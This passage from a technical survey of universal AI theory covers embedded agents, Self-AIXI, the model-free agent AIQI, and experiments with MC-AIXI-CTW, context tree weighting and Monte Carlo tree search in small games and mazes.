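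An agent's beliefs about universes can link its policy to the policies of others. Two AI systems built from the same base model will tend to act alike, so each can treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. In the version Meulemans and colleagues use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that knows it faces a copy expects the copy to match its choice, so it cooperates and earns 2. In a Nash equilibrium, both defect because each takes the other's action as fixed.

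The agents don't need to know at the start that they are copies. Suppose each cares only about the current round, assigns probability P to the other being a copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. Cooperating earns 1 more than defecting if the other is a copy, and 1 less if it is independent, whatever the other does. Each agent should therefore cooperate when P is above 1/2.

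Let α be the starting value of P, and let m be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in every round so far against an opponent who did the same. After a run of mutual defections,

P = α / (α + (1 − α) · m)

At the start m is 1, so agents with α = 0.2 defect. Because they are copies, they always make the same choice, and each matching round makes coincidence a less likely explanation. Once m falls below 0.25, P exceeds 1/2 and both cooperate from then on. If a tenth of the prior is on policies that never stop defecting, m can't fall below 0.1. Agents with α = 0.05 then defect forever, because their P never rises above 0.34.

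The outcome depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that Ockham's razor favours a large α, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. They prove that Solomonoff's prior always links an agent's policy to its environment to some degree.

Linking beliefs about the policy and the environment can also improve prediction. Suppose a policy and an environment each have a weight of 2^(−1000) when considered separately, but a joint weight of 2^(−1010) because the environment contains a copy of the agent. The upper limit on total prediction error is then about half as large for an agent with linked beliefs as for one that treats the two as independent. The actual errors may still be the same, since these are only upper limits. The advantage is guaranteed only on average, over universes drawn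 from the agent's own prior.

### A new equilibrium and what it leaves open

Meulemans and colleagues define the embedded equilibrium to describe the policies such agents end up with. As in a Nash equilibrium, each policy is a best reply. In a Nash equilibrium, however, an agent considering an action it never takes assumes that the other policies would stay the same. In an embedded equilibrium, all the agents share an account of how their policies depend on one another. This account may imply that if one twin defected, the other would too, in which case mutual cooperation between twins is an equilibrium.

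A subjective version drops the shared account. Each agent replies optimally to its own beliefs, and those beliefs must match what happens. In repeated games with known payoffs, agents with a grain of truth converge to approximate subjective equilibria if they give every possible history some probability. If they all use the same mixture, their play comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. If their priors don't link their own policies with those of others, they approach ordinary Nash equilibria, as in Kalai and Lehrer's result.

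The framework predicts much less when the payoffs are unknown. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies, in any environment, is then a subjective equilibrium for some beliefs, which can be dogmatic ones that the agent never tests. In this setting, the subjective embedded equilibrium is equivalent to its ordinary Nash counterpart. An agent that treats itself as separate from the world can reach the same cooperation by wrongly believing that its action causes the other player's. The framework remains distinctive in how it explains the cooperation and in its case for a prior that favours it.

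The cooperation also depends on a choice of decision theory, which doesn't follow from placing the agent inside its world. The agent could keep the same beliefs about universes but update them only on percepts, as causal decision theory requires. Its own choice would then give it no evidence about its twin's. Meulemans and colleagues favor the evidential version because it opens up new ways to cooperate and because it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities. The first reason will not persuade anyone who thinks that defecting against a twin is rational.

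### Whether an oracle can explain bounded agents

Reflective oracles make mutual prediction consistent, but real agents have no oracle. The theorems about groups also require every agent to use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they may assign different outputs to programs that never produce any, so an agent with a different oracle might follow a policy outside its opponents' class. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify. They suggest, more speculatively, that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. This is less of a problem for a single agent predicting itself, because it can use its own oracle throughout and the environment need not use one.

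Meulemans and colleagues object that a reflective oracle turns the missing probability of silent programs into arbitrary predictions, which then enter the agent's mixture. They propose instead a reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the mixture's own predictions and leaves the missing probability out. They prove that one exists for every lower semicomputable prior. But all agents that use it must share the same prior, and each may consult it only a limited number of times per action. The limit rules out exact planning over an infinite horizon, so the agents plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on predictions of their own behaviour after that.

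Limit computability partly answers the objection that these agents are unrealistic, since a program can approximate the oracle's answers by revising its guesses until they settle. People who reason about one another's reasoning must stop somewhere, and an oracle is one way to model how they do. But the convergence theorems apply only to the oracle's final answers. As with limit-computable AIXI, they guarantee nothing for agents that must act on provisional answers.

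Wyeth is optimistic that work of this kind will succeed. In the introduction to a series of essays, *AIXI Agent foundations*, he argues that researchers should state AIXI's alleged failures rigorously within the theory, and he expects that many can be repaired or will not arise in practice. Wyeth and Hutter see unlimited computation as the serious limitation of reflective AIXI because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat its own improvement. The agent already finishes every calculation between one percept and the next, so a faster processor would not help it.

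## Replacing planning or the world model by prediction

AIXI both predicts percepts and searches for the best plan. Practical algorithms often reduce or skip one of these tasks. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that plays chess and Go, trains a network to predict the moves its search will select, so that the next search starts from better guesses. Model-free algorithms learn directly how good each action is, without predicting percepts. Since 2023, theorists have defined one universal agent that works without search and another that uses neither search nor a world model.

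### An agent that predicts its own actions

Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define Self-AIXI, which replaces the search with a forecast of the agent's own behaviour. It keeps AIXI's mixture ξ over environments and adds a second mixture, ζ, over policies. Each time the agent acts, policies that gave the action a high probability gain weight in ζ, just as environments in ξ gain weight by predicting percepts. To choose an action a after a history h, the agent compares the values of

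Q(h, a) = expected discounted reward in ξ from taking a now and then acting as ζ predicts

and takes the action with the highest one. AIXI would assume the best possible action at every later step, while Self-AIXI optimises only the present one.

The improvements accumulate because each chosen action is at least as good as what ζ predicted, and once that action is part of the history, ζ learns to predict similar ones. The agent therefore compares its next actions on the assumption that it will behave slightly better in the future. It still has to average over possible futures, but Catt and colleagues point out that the value of an agent's own current behaviour is typically easier to estimate than the value of optimal behaviour.

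The theory needs ζ to include Self-AIXI's own policy, which depends on ζ. Catt and colleagues assumed this without giving an example of such a ζ. Reflective oracles provide one, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* applies them to Self-AIXI. The paper also suggests that the agent resembles human planners, who make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

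An agent can benefit from predicting its own actions. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its processor and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms because it assumes, each time it plans, that it will behave properly. A self-predicting agent can learn from its past actions that it misbehaves in those rooms, and avoid them.

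### The disputed convergence proof

Catt and colleagues set out to prove that Self-AIXI's value approaches AIXI's on the histories that Self-AIXI produces. The argument has two steps:

1. ζ learns to predict the agent's actions. The best single action then earns hardly more than ζ already expects, so the gain from one step of improvement falls below any margin β.
2. If the gain is below β, the predicted policy's shortfall from the optimum is below β/(1 − γ(1 + α)).

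Step 2 requires an assumption that Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy". Under this assumption, the average shortfall after whichever action leads to the largest one is at most 1 + α times the average shortfall after the agent's own action, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and β = 0.001, the shortfall is at most about 0.018. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the assumption holds except in some exotic classes of environments.

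Wyeth objects that it "essentially assumes the conclusion", and gives the example of an agent that wants to get from one island to another. The agent is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying put gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Jumping gives nothing at first, and afterwards swimming gives 1 per step and sinking gives 0. With γ = 0.9, jumping and then swimming is worth 0.9, so an AIXI that knows this environment jumps.

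Self-AIXI might not jump. If its self-model gives probability q to swimming after a jump, jumping is worth 0.9q, so the agent jumps only if q is above 5/9, or about 0.56. If q is 0.4, it stays on the island, and its record then contains only staying. If the policies that stay differ only in what they would do in the water, this record leaves q at 0.4. The agent is wrong about itself, because once in the water it would compare a value of 1 for swimming with 0 for not swimming, and swim.

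The predicted policy's shortfall in this example is 0.4 on the island and 0.6 after a jump, a ratio of 1.5. The assumption requires a ratio below 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The ratio is below this limit exactly when q is above 5/9, which is the same condition under which the agent jumps. Wyeth's objection is therefore literally correct, at least in this example.

Wyeth tried to replace the assumption with a more transparent one, that the agent's beliefs stay close to the true environment combined with the agent's actual policy. He has since marked the resulting theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

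Even if the assumption held, Self-AIXI would only match AIXI, which explores too little. Catt and colleagues also prove a version of the self-optimising theorem, but it needs a further assumption about the self-model, and they had not yet found an interesting class of environments and policies that satisfies all the theorem's conditions.

### A self-model that expects to give up

Planning a fixed number of steps ahead doesn't solve the problem. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues consider agents that optimise their next k actions and predict their later ones, with Self-AIXI as the case k = 1. They disprove the conjecture by constructing, for every fixed k, a computable environment and a reference machine for which the agent never converges to the best policy under its own beliefs.

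The agent can go up or down. The reference machine gives very short codes to several copies of one program, which combines the true environment with the policy of always going up. Nine copies, with codes of one to nine bits and a total weight of at least 0.998, are enough to keep the agent's beliefs within 0.01 of the intended ones.

Going down k times in a row refutes "always up", so the machine also has to control what the agent expects after that. It pairs every program except "always up" with a modified copy that goes up forever after k downs in a row. The copy's code is at least eight bits shorter than the original's, so the copy has at least 256 times the weight. The agent therefore expects to go up, and if it ever went down k times in a row, it would expect to go back up.

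From the start, this agent is almost certain of the true environment, and its percepts never give it evidence against that belief. It fails only because of what it believes about itself. A plan of k steps can't override its prediction of what it will do at step k + 1. For example, suppose the next island is k + 1 strokes away, and the swimmer believes it will always turn back after k. No plan of k strokes would get it across, so it would never set out.

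The proof builds on Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors and, like theirs, uses a specially designed reference machine. It shows that no guarantee can hold for every reference machine, but it doesn't establish how common such traps are. The result also depends on k being fixed. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if k grows without limit and the errors in the agent's calculations shrink to zero, groups of such agents converge to approximate subjective equilibria without the disputed assumption. But letting k grow brings back the deep search that Self-AIXI was meant to avoid.

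### Why random actions break the trap

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) keep the single step of improvement and add random exploration. Their version of Self-AIXI picks an action uniformly at random with a small fixed probability τ. If the agent's policy class contains the resulting policy, the agent's value eventually comes within a margin ε of the best possible in every environment in its environment class. The margin depends on τ and can't shrink to zero while τ stays fixed.

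In the island example with τ = 0.01, the agent jumps by accident with probability 0.005 at each step, so its first jump comes after about 200 steps on average. Once in the water, it swims with probability 0.995, even though it had expected to sink.

The general proof relies on every action having a probability of at least τ divided by the number of actions. With two actions and τ = 0.01, any sequence of three actions therefore has a probability of at least 0.005³, or about 1 in 8 million, wherever the agent is. A false belief about what would happen after those three actions makes the agent's predictions of its own future wrong by a fixed amount. But those predictions converge to the truth, so such a belief can't last. Without exploration, a sequence of actions can have a probability of zero, and false beliefs about what would follow it then don't make the agent's predictions less accurate.

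Kim and Lee then relate the total shortfall to the gain still available from one step of improvement:

shortfall now ≤ gain from one step of improvement + γ · expected shortfall one step later

The later shortfall occurs in a possible future that the agent may never choose, so Catt and colleagues needed their assumption. Kim and Lee apply the inequality repeatedly, and exploration makes the gain small at each step of that possible future. After L steps, the remaining term is at most γ^L, because no shortfall exceeds 1.

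Random exploration is dangerous in worlds with traps. The swimmer that jumps by accident also has a 0.5% chance of sinking, so an agent that had to swim every day would eventually drown. The drowned agent would still count as optimal under this standard, as it would under the other asymptotic ones.

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), Hayashi and Takahashi connect Self-AIXI with a different motive for exploring: empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions influence what it later observes. They add a term to Self-AIXI's objective that penalises the difference between the optimal policy and the self-model, and interpret this term as a form of empowerment. Setting the term's weight to zero restores the original objective, so the connection to empowerment depends on adding the term. The term also uses the optimal policy, which the agent doesn't know. They acknowledge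 that Self-AIXI must still explore enough to collect the right data.

### AIQI: predicting returns instead of percepts

Self-AIXI still has a model of the world. Kim and Lee's main result concerns an agent without one, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction, where "Q" is the usual symbol for the value of an action). AIQI is the first model-free agent proved to be asymptotically ε-optimal in general environments, meaning that, with probability 1, its value eventually comes within ε of the best possible and stays there.

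AIQI predicts its return, the discounted reward over the next H steps:

return at step t = (1 − γ) · (rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(H−1) · rₜ₊H₋₁)

AIQI rounds the return down to a multiple of 1/M. With M = 1,000, a return of 0.73468 becomes 0.734, so the agent only has to predict one of 1,000 possible symbols. Its hypotheses, called return-predictors, give probabilities for this symbol based on the history and the latest action. A Bayesian mixture weights them by how well they predicted earlier returns. AIQI then takes the action with the highest expected return, except that with probability τ it acts at random.

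The agent knows the return for step t only after it has received H rewards, but an ordinary sequence predictor must receive each symbol before it predicts the next. Kim and Lee therefore insert returns into the history only once every N steps, with N at least H, and use N separate predictors that start at different steps.

For example, let H be 3 and N be 4. At step 9, the agent uses the predictor whose history has returns inserted at steps 1 and 5. The return for step 5 depends on the rewards at steps 5, 6 and 7, which have all arrived. The return for step 8 is not yet available, because it depends on the reward from step 10. At step 10, the agent switches to the predictor with returns at steps 2 and 6.

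A period of N = H would be enough to make every inserted return available. The proof needs a longer period because it follows possible futures for N − H steps beyond the present, and every inserted return must be available throughout those steps.

### The settings for a margin of 0.1

Kim and Lee's theorem gives explicit settings for any margin. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, they are as follows:

| Setting | Requirement | Value |
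|---|---|---|
| Exploration rate τ | at most ε(1 − γ)/10 | 0.001 |
| Number of rounding levels M | at least 10/(ε(1 − γ)) | 1,000 |
| Length of return H | at most ε(1 − γ)/10 of the discount weight lies beyond it | 66 steps |
| Insertion period N | at least H + log(ε/5)/log γ | 104 steps |

The proof divides the margin of 0.1 between several sources of error. Rounding, cutting off the return after 66 steps and acting at random each contribute at most 0.002 per step, or at most 0.06 in total after discounting. The proof covers possible futures up to 39 steps ahead, and later steps contribute at most 0.02. The remaining 0.02 allows for errors in the predicted probabilities.

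With two actions available, the agent takes each with probability at least 0.0005, so a particular sequence of 39 exploratory actions may have a probability of only about 10⁻¹²⁹. The proof applies only once the agent's predictions about its own future are accurate to about that level. AIQI might do well much sooner, but the theorem gives no useful estimate of when.

The guarantee also requires a grain of truth, meaning that each class of return-predictors must include the true probabilities of AIQI's returns. These probabilities depend on AIQI's own policy, and therefore on the predictors themselves. Reflective oracles again provide such a class. AIXI avoids this requirement as long as its environment contains no agents like it, because it never has to predict its own actions.

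Lattimore and Hutter's theorem against deterministic policies doesn't apply to AIQI, which explores at random. AIQI also comes within ε of the best value under any mixture over its environments, a standard AIXI meets by definition. This doesn't contradict AIXI's failure to explore, because the comparison starts from AIQI's own history, which already includes what it learned by exploring.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that model-free learning is unsuited to worlds with other learning agents, because it improves a policy using past data and assumes that the environment doesn't change. In theory, AIQI avoids this problem because its predictors use the whole history and can represent change. Kim and Lee prove that a group of AIQI agents converges to an ε-Nash equilibrium if each has a grain of truth about the others. The objection still applies to ordinary model-free algorithms, which lack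 such predictors.

### Learning from someone else's behaviour

Without a world model, the agent loses a guarantee. Hutter's self-optimising theorem for Bayes-optimal agents also holds when another policy produced the history. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI has no such guarantee, even with a margin of ε.

Their counterexample consists of short episodes with a reward only at the end. In the two-step version with ε = 0.1, the rewards are as follows:

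- Playing action 1 twice pays 1.
- Playing action 1 and then something else pays 0.
- Starting with any other action pays 0.2.

The policy that produced the history picks its first action at random. After a first action of 1, it plays 1 again only 10% of the time. The average reward in the history is therefore 0.1 after starting with action 1 and 0.2 after starting with anything else. AIQI learns these averages correctly and avoids action 1, so its reward is about 0.2 per episode instead of 1.

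An agent with a world model could use the same records to learn that two 1s in a row give a reward of 1, and then plan to play them. AIQI can't learn this plan from the records because its predictions of return reflect the old policy's tendency not to follow a first 1 with a second. It would eventually find the plan if it controlled its own actions and had a grain of truth.

### Recovering a world model from a policy

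Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *General Agents Contain World Models*. They consider agents that accept many different goals, such as reaching one state and then another, in a finite Markov decision process where every state is reachable from every other. If an agent achieves many-step goals nearly as often as possible, its policy alone is enough to reconstruct approximate transition probabilities of the environment. The reconstruction becomes more accurate as the agent gets better and the goals get longer.

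The method offers the agent carefully chosen pairs of goals. Suppose pressing a button turns a light green with an unknown probability. The agent may aim for at most 70 green lights in 100 presses or for more than 70, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. A competent agent picks the more likely goal, so varying the threshold reveals the probability. If the agent's choice switches when the threshold passes 62, the probability of green is about 0.62. Richens and colleagues also prove that this kind of reconstruction fails for agents that pursue only one-step goals.

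The two results are compatible. Kim and Lee prove that an agent can do well without calculating probabilities for percepts, while Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can work out such probabilities from the choices of a sufficiently versatile agent. AIQI pursues a single reward, and its policy need not reveal anything about parts of the world that don't affect that reward. Sometimes there is almost no difference between predicting reward and modeling the world. If the reward is 1 whenever the light is green, an agent that predicts its next reward has a model of the light.

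One could give AIQI varied goals by displaying them in its observations and rewarding success. If it became nearly optimal at each goal, the method of Richens and colleagues should recover a world model from its policy. The margin in the table is too wide to guarantee such performance. With γ = 0.9, a single reward of 1 adds at most 0.1 to the agent's value, so an agent with ε = 0.1 could fail any one-off goal and still meet the guarantee. To rule out such a failure on a goal rewarded only after 30 steps, the margin would have to be below about 0.004.

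## Experiments with small programs that approximate AIXI

AIXI's definition requires an average over all programs and a search through every possible future. Veness and colleagues developed the first computationally feasible approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, and published the final version of their paper in 2011. Their agent replaces the average with context tree weighting, a prediction method from data compression, and the full search with Monte Carlo tree search, which had already worked well in programs that play Go. It learned several small games, given in advance only the number of bits that encode its actions and percepts and how large the rewards can be.

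### Context tree weighting

The agent writes its history as a string of bits and predicts each bit of the next percept from the bits just before it. The simplest way to predict a bit is to ignore this context and count the zeros and ones seen so far. After a zeros and b ones, the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator assigns probability (b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1) to the next bit being a one. After three ones and a zero, this is 3.5/5 = 0.7. The added halves keep every probability above 0 and below 1, so the estimator never rules out either value for the next bit.

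A suffix tree keeps separate counts for different contexts. For example, a tree might use only the previous bit as the context if that bit is a 1, and the previous two bits otherwise. This tree has three leaves, for the contexts 1, 10 and 00, with a KT estimator at each leaf.

In place of all programs, MC-AIXI-CTW uses all suffix trees up to a set depth D. There are 2 such trees for D = 1, 26 for D = 3 and 458,330 for D = 5. Most of the experiments used D = 96, for which the number of trees has about 10²⁸ digits. No computer could update them one by one, but a recursion gives their exact weighted average:

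P(context) = ½ · KT(context) + ½ · P(0 + context) · P(1 + context)

KT(context) is the probability that a single estimator assigns to all the bits that have followed this context. The first term means "stop here", and the second means "split on the bit before". At depth D the tree can't split further, so P equals KT.

Take the string 010101, preceded by a 1, with D = 1:

- **Stop.** A single estimator sees three zeros and three ones. It gives the string a probability of 1/2 · 1/4 · 1/2 · 3/8 · 1/2 · 5/12, or 0.00488.
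- **Split on the previous bit.** Every bit after a 1 is a 0, and every bit after a 0 is a 1. Each of the two estimators therefore sees the same bit three times and gives this a probability of 1/2 · 3/4 · 5/6 = 0.3125. The product for both is 0.0977.

The two trees started with equal weight, so the split tree now has 0.0977/(0.0977 + 0.00488), or 95%, of the weight. It assigns a probability of 0.875 to the next bit being 0 and the other tree assigns 0.5, so the mixture assigns 0.857.

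The factors of ½ also determine the prior. A tree has a starting weight of 2^(−c), where c is its number of nodes, not counting leaves at depth D. The tree with contexts 1, 10 and 00 has five nodes, so for D = 96 it starts with a weight of 1/32. This node count replaces program length as the measure of simplicity and is easy to compute. For each new bit, the program updates only the D + 1 nodes along one path, however long the history is.

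Veness and colleagues made two changes to adapt the method to agents. First, the trees use an action's bits as context but never predict them, just as AIXI's mixture takes actions as given. Second, each bit of the percept has its own set of trees, so predictions take the bit's position in the percept into account.

### Monte Carlo tree search

To choose an action, the agent simulates possible futures of m steps and keeps statistics on them in a search tree. Each simulation works as follows:

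1. Start at the present history and move down the search tree, choosing actions by the rule below and drawing each percept at random from the context trees' predictions.
2. On reaching a history that the search has not visited before, add it to the search tree.
3. Continue with random actions until the simulation is m steps long.
4. Use the total reward to update the average at every point the simulation passed through.

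The rule in step 1 picks the action with the highest value of

average reward after the action, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, + C · √(ln T / Tₐ)

where T is the number of visits to the current history, Tₐ is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and C is a constant. Suppose C is √2, a common choice, and the search has tried action A 90 times with an average of 0.6 and action B 10 times with an average of 0.5. The rule gives A a score of 0.92 and B a score of 1.46, so the search tries B. If B's average stayed at 0.5, the search would try it 44 times before returning to A. The search therefore spends most of its time on promising actions without giving up on the others. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average.

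During each simulation, the program updates the context trees on the imagined percepts, as AIXI's planning requires, and then reverses the updates. The program treats an experiment as worthwhile only if it leads to more reward within m steps, and m was between 2 and 12 in these games.

### The test games

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems and a version of Pacman. In Tiger, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other a pot of gold. The agent's reward is −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for opening the other and −1 for listening, which gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. In Extended Tiger, the agent starts on a chair and can hear the tiger only while sitting, but it must stand up before it can open a door. In Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards, the agent faces an opponent that plays an equilibrium strategy.

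In each game, the agent first learned while taking many random actions. It then played 5,000 steps without random actions, and the table gives its average reward per step over those 5,000 steps. The last column shows the results when a simpler planner replaced the tree search. This planner compared only the possible first actions, each followed by random ones.

| Game | Steps of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Average reward | With the simpler planner |
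|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
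| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

These scores are optimal or close to it. The best possible average in Kuhn poker is 1/18, or 0.056. In Tiger, a player that listens until one door has two more reports than the other finds the gold about 97% of the time and earns about 1.08 per step. The agent's 1.12 is therefore within sampling error of good play.

In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it plays rock again. The best strategy is to play scissors against the random moves and paper after each loss to rock. Scissors breaks even on average but loses to rock a third of the time, and paper then wins for certain. This strategy earns an average of 0.25 per round, exactly what MC-AIXI-CTW scored.

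Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with U-Tree and Active-LZ, two earlier algorithms that also learn from histories. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on every problem where they ran. Active-LZ learned much more slowly and couldn't play noughts and crosses, because it must go through every possible percept at each step. U-Tree did well on most problems but became too slow for long runs. No reference implementation of U-Tree was available, so they wrote their own and had to make several design choices.

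The simpler planner did nearly as well as tree search on every problem except Extended Tiger and rock-paper-scissors. Veness and colleagues conclude that in most of these games an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead. The results are therefore good evidence for context tree weighting but only limited evidence for tree search.

These experiments are even weaker evidence for AIXI's account of exploration. AIXI explores only when exploring is part of its best plan, but MC-AIXI-CTW planned too few steps ahead for that, so Veness and colleagues added random actions that became less frequent over time. Under these schedules, the agent was still acting at random 61% of the time after 500,000 steps of noughts and crosses, and 90% of the time after 10,000 steps of rock-paper-scissors. They also chose a different combination of context depth, planning horizon and exploration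 schedule for each game, whereas a fully general agent would have to work without someone who knows the game choosing its settings.

A new round always follows in these games, so no mistake is permanent and the games can't show how the agent would cope with traps. They also don't test the value of a universal prior, because suffix trees are enough to play all eight well and a wider class of programs would have nothing to improve.

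### Pacman with limited sight

The Pacman agent moves through a 17-by-17-square maze but observes only 16 bits, which show the walls next to it, any ghosts or food in a direct line of sight, whether food is close enough to smell, and whether a power pill is active. It loses 1 point for each move, 10 for running into a wall and 50 for being caught by a ghost. It gains 10 points for eating a food pellet and 100 for clearing the maze. The game has about 10⁶⁰ underlying states, and nobody knows the best policy.

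The agent's average reward rose as it gained experience, in runs of up to 250,000 steps, and as the number of simulations per action increased from 500 to 5,000. Veness, Ng and colleagues watched it play and found that it had learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It hadn't learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight.

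The settings may explain the erratic movement. Each step of this game takes 26 bits, so a 96-bit context covers fewer than four steps, and the search looked only four steps ahead. In an empty corridor, nothing in the agent's memory or plan would favor one direction over another. Longer contexts and plans require more computation, and the agent needs enough experience to fill in the counts for each context. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

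### Which theorems survive

Context tree weighting keeps a version of Solomonoff's error bound for a much narrower class of environments. The next percept must depend only on the last n steps, in a way that never changes, and the context must be long enough to cover those steps. The total expected squared error then grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, whereas Solomonoff's total stays finite. The logarithm arises because the agent has to estimate an unknown probability at each leaf of the tree. For a tree with ten leaves, this adds at most about 93 bits of loss over the first million predictions. The average error per step still goes to zero, and so does the average error in the agent's estimate of the total reward from any fixed policy over a fixed number of steps.

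Outside this class, the agent can fail in very simple worlds. Suppose a light comes on only at every thousandth step. A short program describes this pattern, so AIXI would learn it after a few mistakes. But if each step takes up 4 bits, a context of 96 bits covers only the last 24 steps. Step 999 then looks the same to the agent as step 500, so it cannot learn to predict when the light will come on, however much experience it has.

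For a given model and horizon, the estimates from Monte Carlo tree search provably converge to the exact expectimax values as the number of simulations grows. This guarantee doesn't bound the error after 500 simulations.

The self-optimising theorem holds only in part. Veness and colleagues prove it for a planner with a countable class of ergodic environments in which the next percept depends on the last n steps. They acknowledge that the argument for their own agent "isn't completely rigorous", because a KT estimator covers a continuous range of probabilities, which makes the class uncountable. They suggest replacing each estimator with a fine grid of fixed probabilities. That would make the class countable, but the theorem also assumes a planner that looks ahead to the end of its life, and the agent in the experiments looked at most 12 steps ahead.

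### Contexts made of features

A suffix tree can split only on the most recent bits. Veness and colleagues pointed out that the same recursion works if each split is based on any yes-or-no question about the history, such as whether a ghost has appeared to the north in the last 20 steps. One such question can replace hundreds of bits of context, but a person or a program has to choose the questions.

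Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) introduce an agent called Φ-AIXI-CTW in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*. A designer writes candidate features in higher-order logic, and the method selects among them by solving an optimisation problem. The agent combines the selected features with context tree weighting and the same tree search as MC-AIXI-CTW. They call it the richest direct approximation of AIXI known at the time. It can handle environments where the relevant event happened long ago, if one of the candidate features records that event.

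Φ-AIXI-CTW selects its features at the start and can't revise them if the environment turns out to depend on something else. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) extends the design so that the agent can take in new knowledge while it is running. Both designs rely more on prior knowledge than AIXI does, since the agent's success depends partly on which features people supply.

### Comparing universal agents in a maze

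The theorems on exploration favour agents such as Thompson sampling over AIXI, but they apply only in the limit. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compared approximate versions of these agents over a few hundred steps. The software, AIXIjs, runs in a web browser and places an agent in a grid maze, where it senses only the walls next to it. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 10 for hitting a wall, and one square contains a dispenser that gives 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step. The main experiments used a 10 × 10 grid, 50 runs for each agent, 600 simulations per action and a planning horizon of 6 steps.

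According to *AIXIjs* (2017), the thesis that describes the software, context tree weighting would have taken too long to learn these mazes for a practical demonstration. A list of all possible mazes is also out of the question, since a 6 × 6 grid with only two kinds of square already has 2³⁶, or about 70 billion. The agents therefore used one of two models with built-in knowledge:

- The location model knows the whole maze except for the position of the dispenser, which leaves at most 100 hypotheses.
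- The tile model has to learn the layout and keeps a separate estimate for each square. After n visits to a square without a reward, it gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the square is empty.

AIXI collected significantly more reward with the tile model, although that model starts with less knowledge. With the location model, AIXI has no uncertainty left once it finds the dispenser, so it stays there. With the tile model, after one unrewarded visit to a square, it still believes the square has a one-in-three chance of giving a reward, so it has more reason to explore. With both models, it had effectively stopped exploring by about step 150. In one run on a 20 × 20 grid, it settled for a poor dispenser and never found a better one elsewhere in the maze. Orseau's theorem predicts this behaviour, but the theorem concerns AIXI's exact policy, and the short planning horizon may have contributed.

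Thompson sampling did worse than AIXI despite its stronger guarantee. Each hypothesis it draws places the dispenser on one square, so the agent goes there and waits, which is a slow way to search a maze. If the square is more than six steps away, the reward is beyond the planning horizon and the agent does nothing useful. AIXI plans with all the hypotheses at once and keeps moving towards squares it hasn't visited. The difference shrank when both agents had a horizon of 10 steps and 100 milliseconds per action, because planning with one hypothesis is much faster than planning with the whole mixture.

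These results depend on the planner as much as on the agents. With γ = 0.99, the next six steps hold only about 6% of the total discount weight, while the proofs for Thompson sampling require the agent to follow each hypothesis for a full effective horizon. The search also treats every history as new, so it wastes many simulations on plans in which the agent walks in circles. AIXI did worse when the dispenser gave a reward every time than when it gave one 75% of the time. Aslanides and colleagues explain that a reliable dispenser lets the agent rule out hypotheses quickly, and the few that remain may all lie beyond the planning horizon.

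The experimenters also tested an agent that acts on the simplest hypothesis it hasn't yet refuted. It clearly beat a version of AIXI that gave all hypotheses equal starting weights, but this is weak evidence for Ockham's razor. The hypotheses in the location model all have programs of about the same length, so the experimenters ranked them by position, row by row from the corner where the agent starts, which made the agent check nearby squares first. In a maze with the dispenser in the opposite corner, the same ranking would put the true hypothesis last.

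The results agreed most clearly with theory for agents that seek knowledge instead of reward. Agents that seek improbable percepts tended to stay at the dispenser, because its random rewards were the main remaining source of surprise. An agent that seeks information about its environment found the dispenser by step 36, ignored it, and had explored more than 90% of the maze by step 440.

### Predicting returns instead of simulating the future

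A simulation feeds the model's predictions back into the model, so small errors can build up over many steps. Veness, Bellemare and colleagues (2014), in *Compress and Control*, avoided this by predicting the return, the total reward over the next m steps, without generating the steps in between. They sort past states by the action taken and the return that followed, and train a separate compression model on each group. To evaluate an action in a new state, they combine two quantities with Bayes' rule:

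probability of return z ∝ (probability of the state among those followed by z) · (how often z followed this action)

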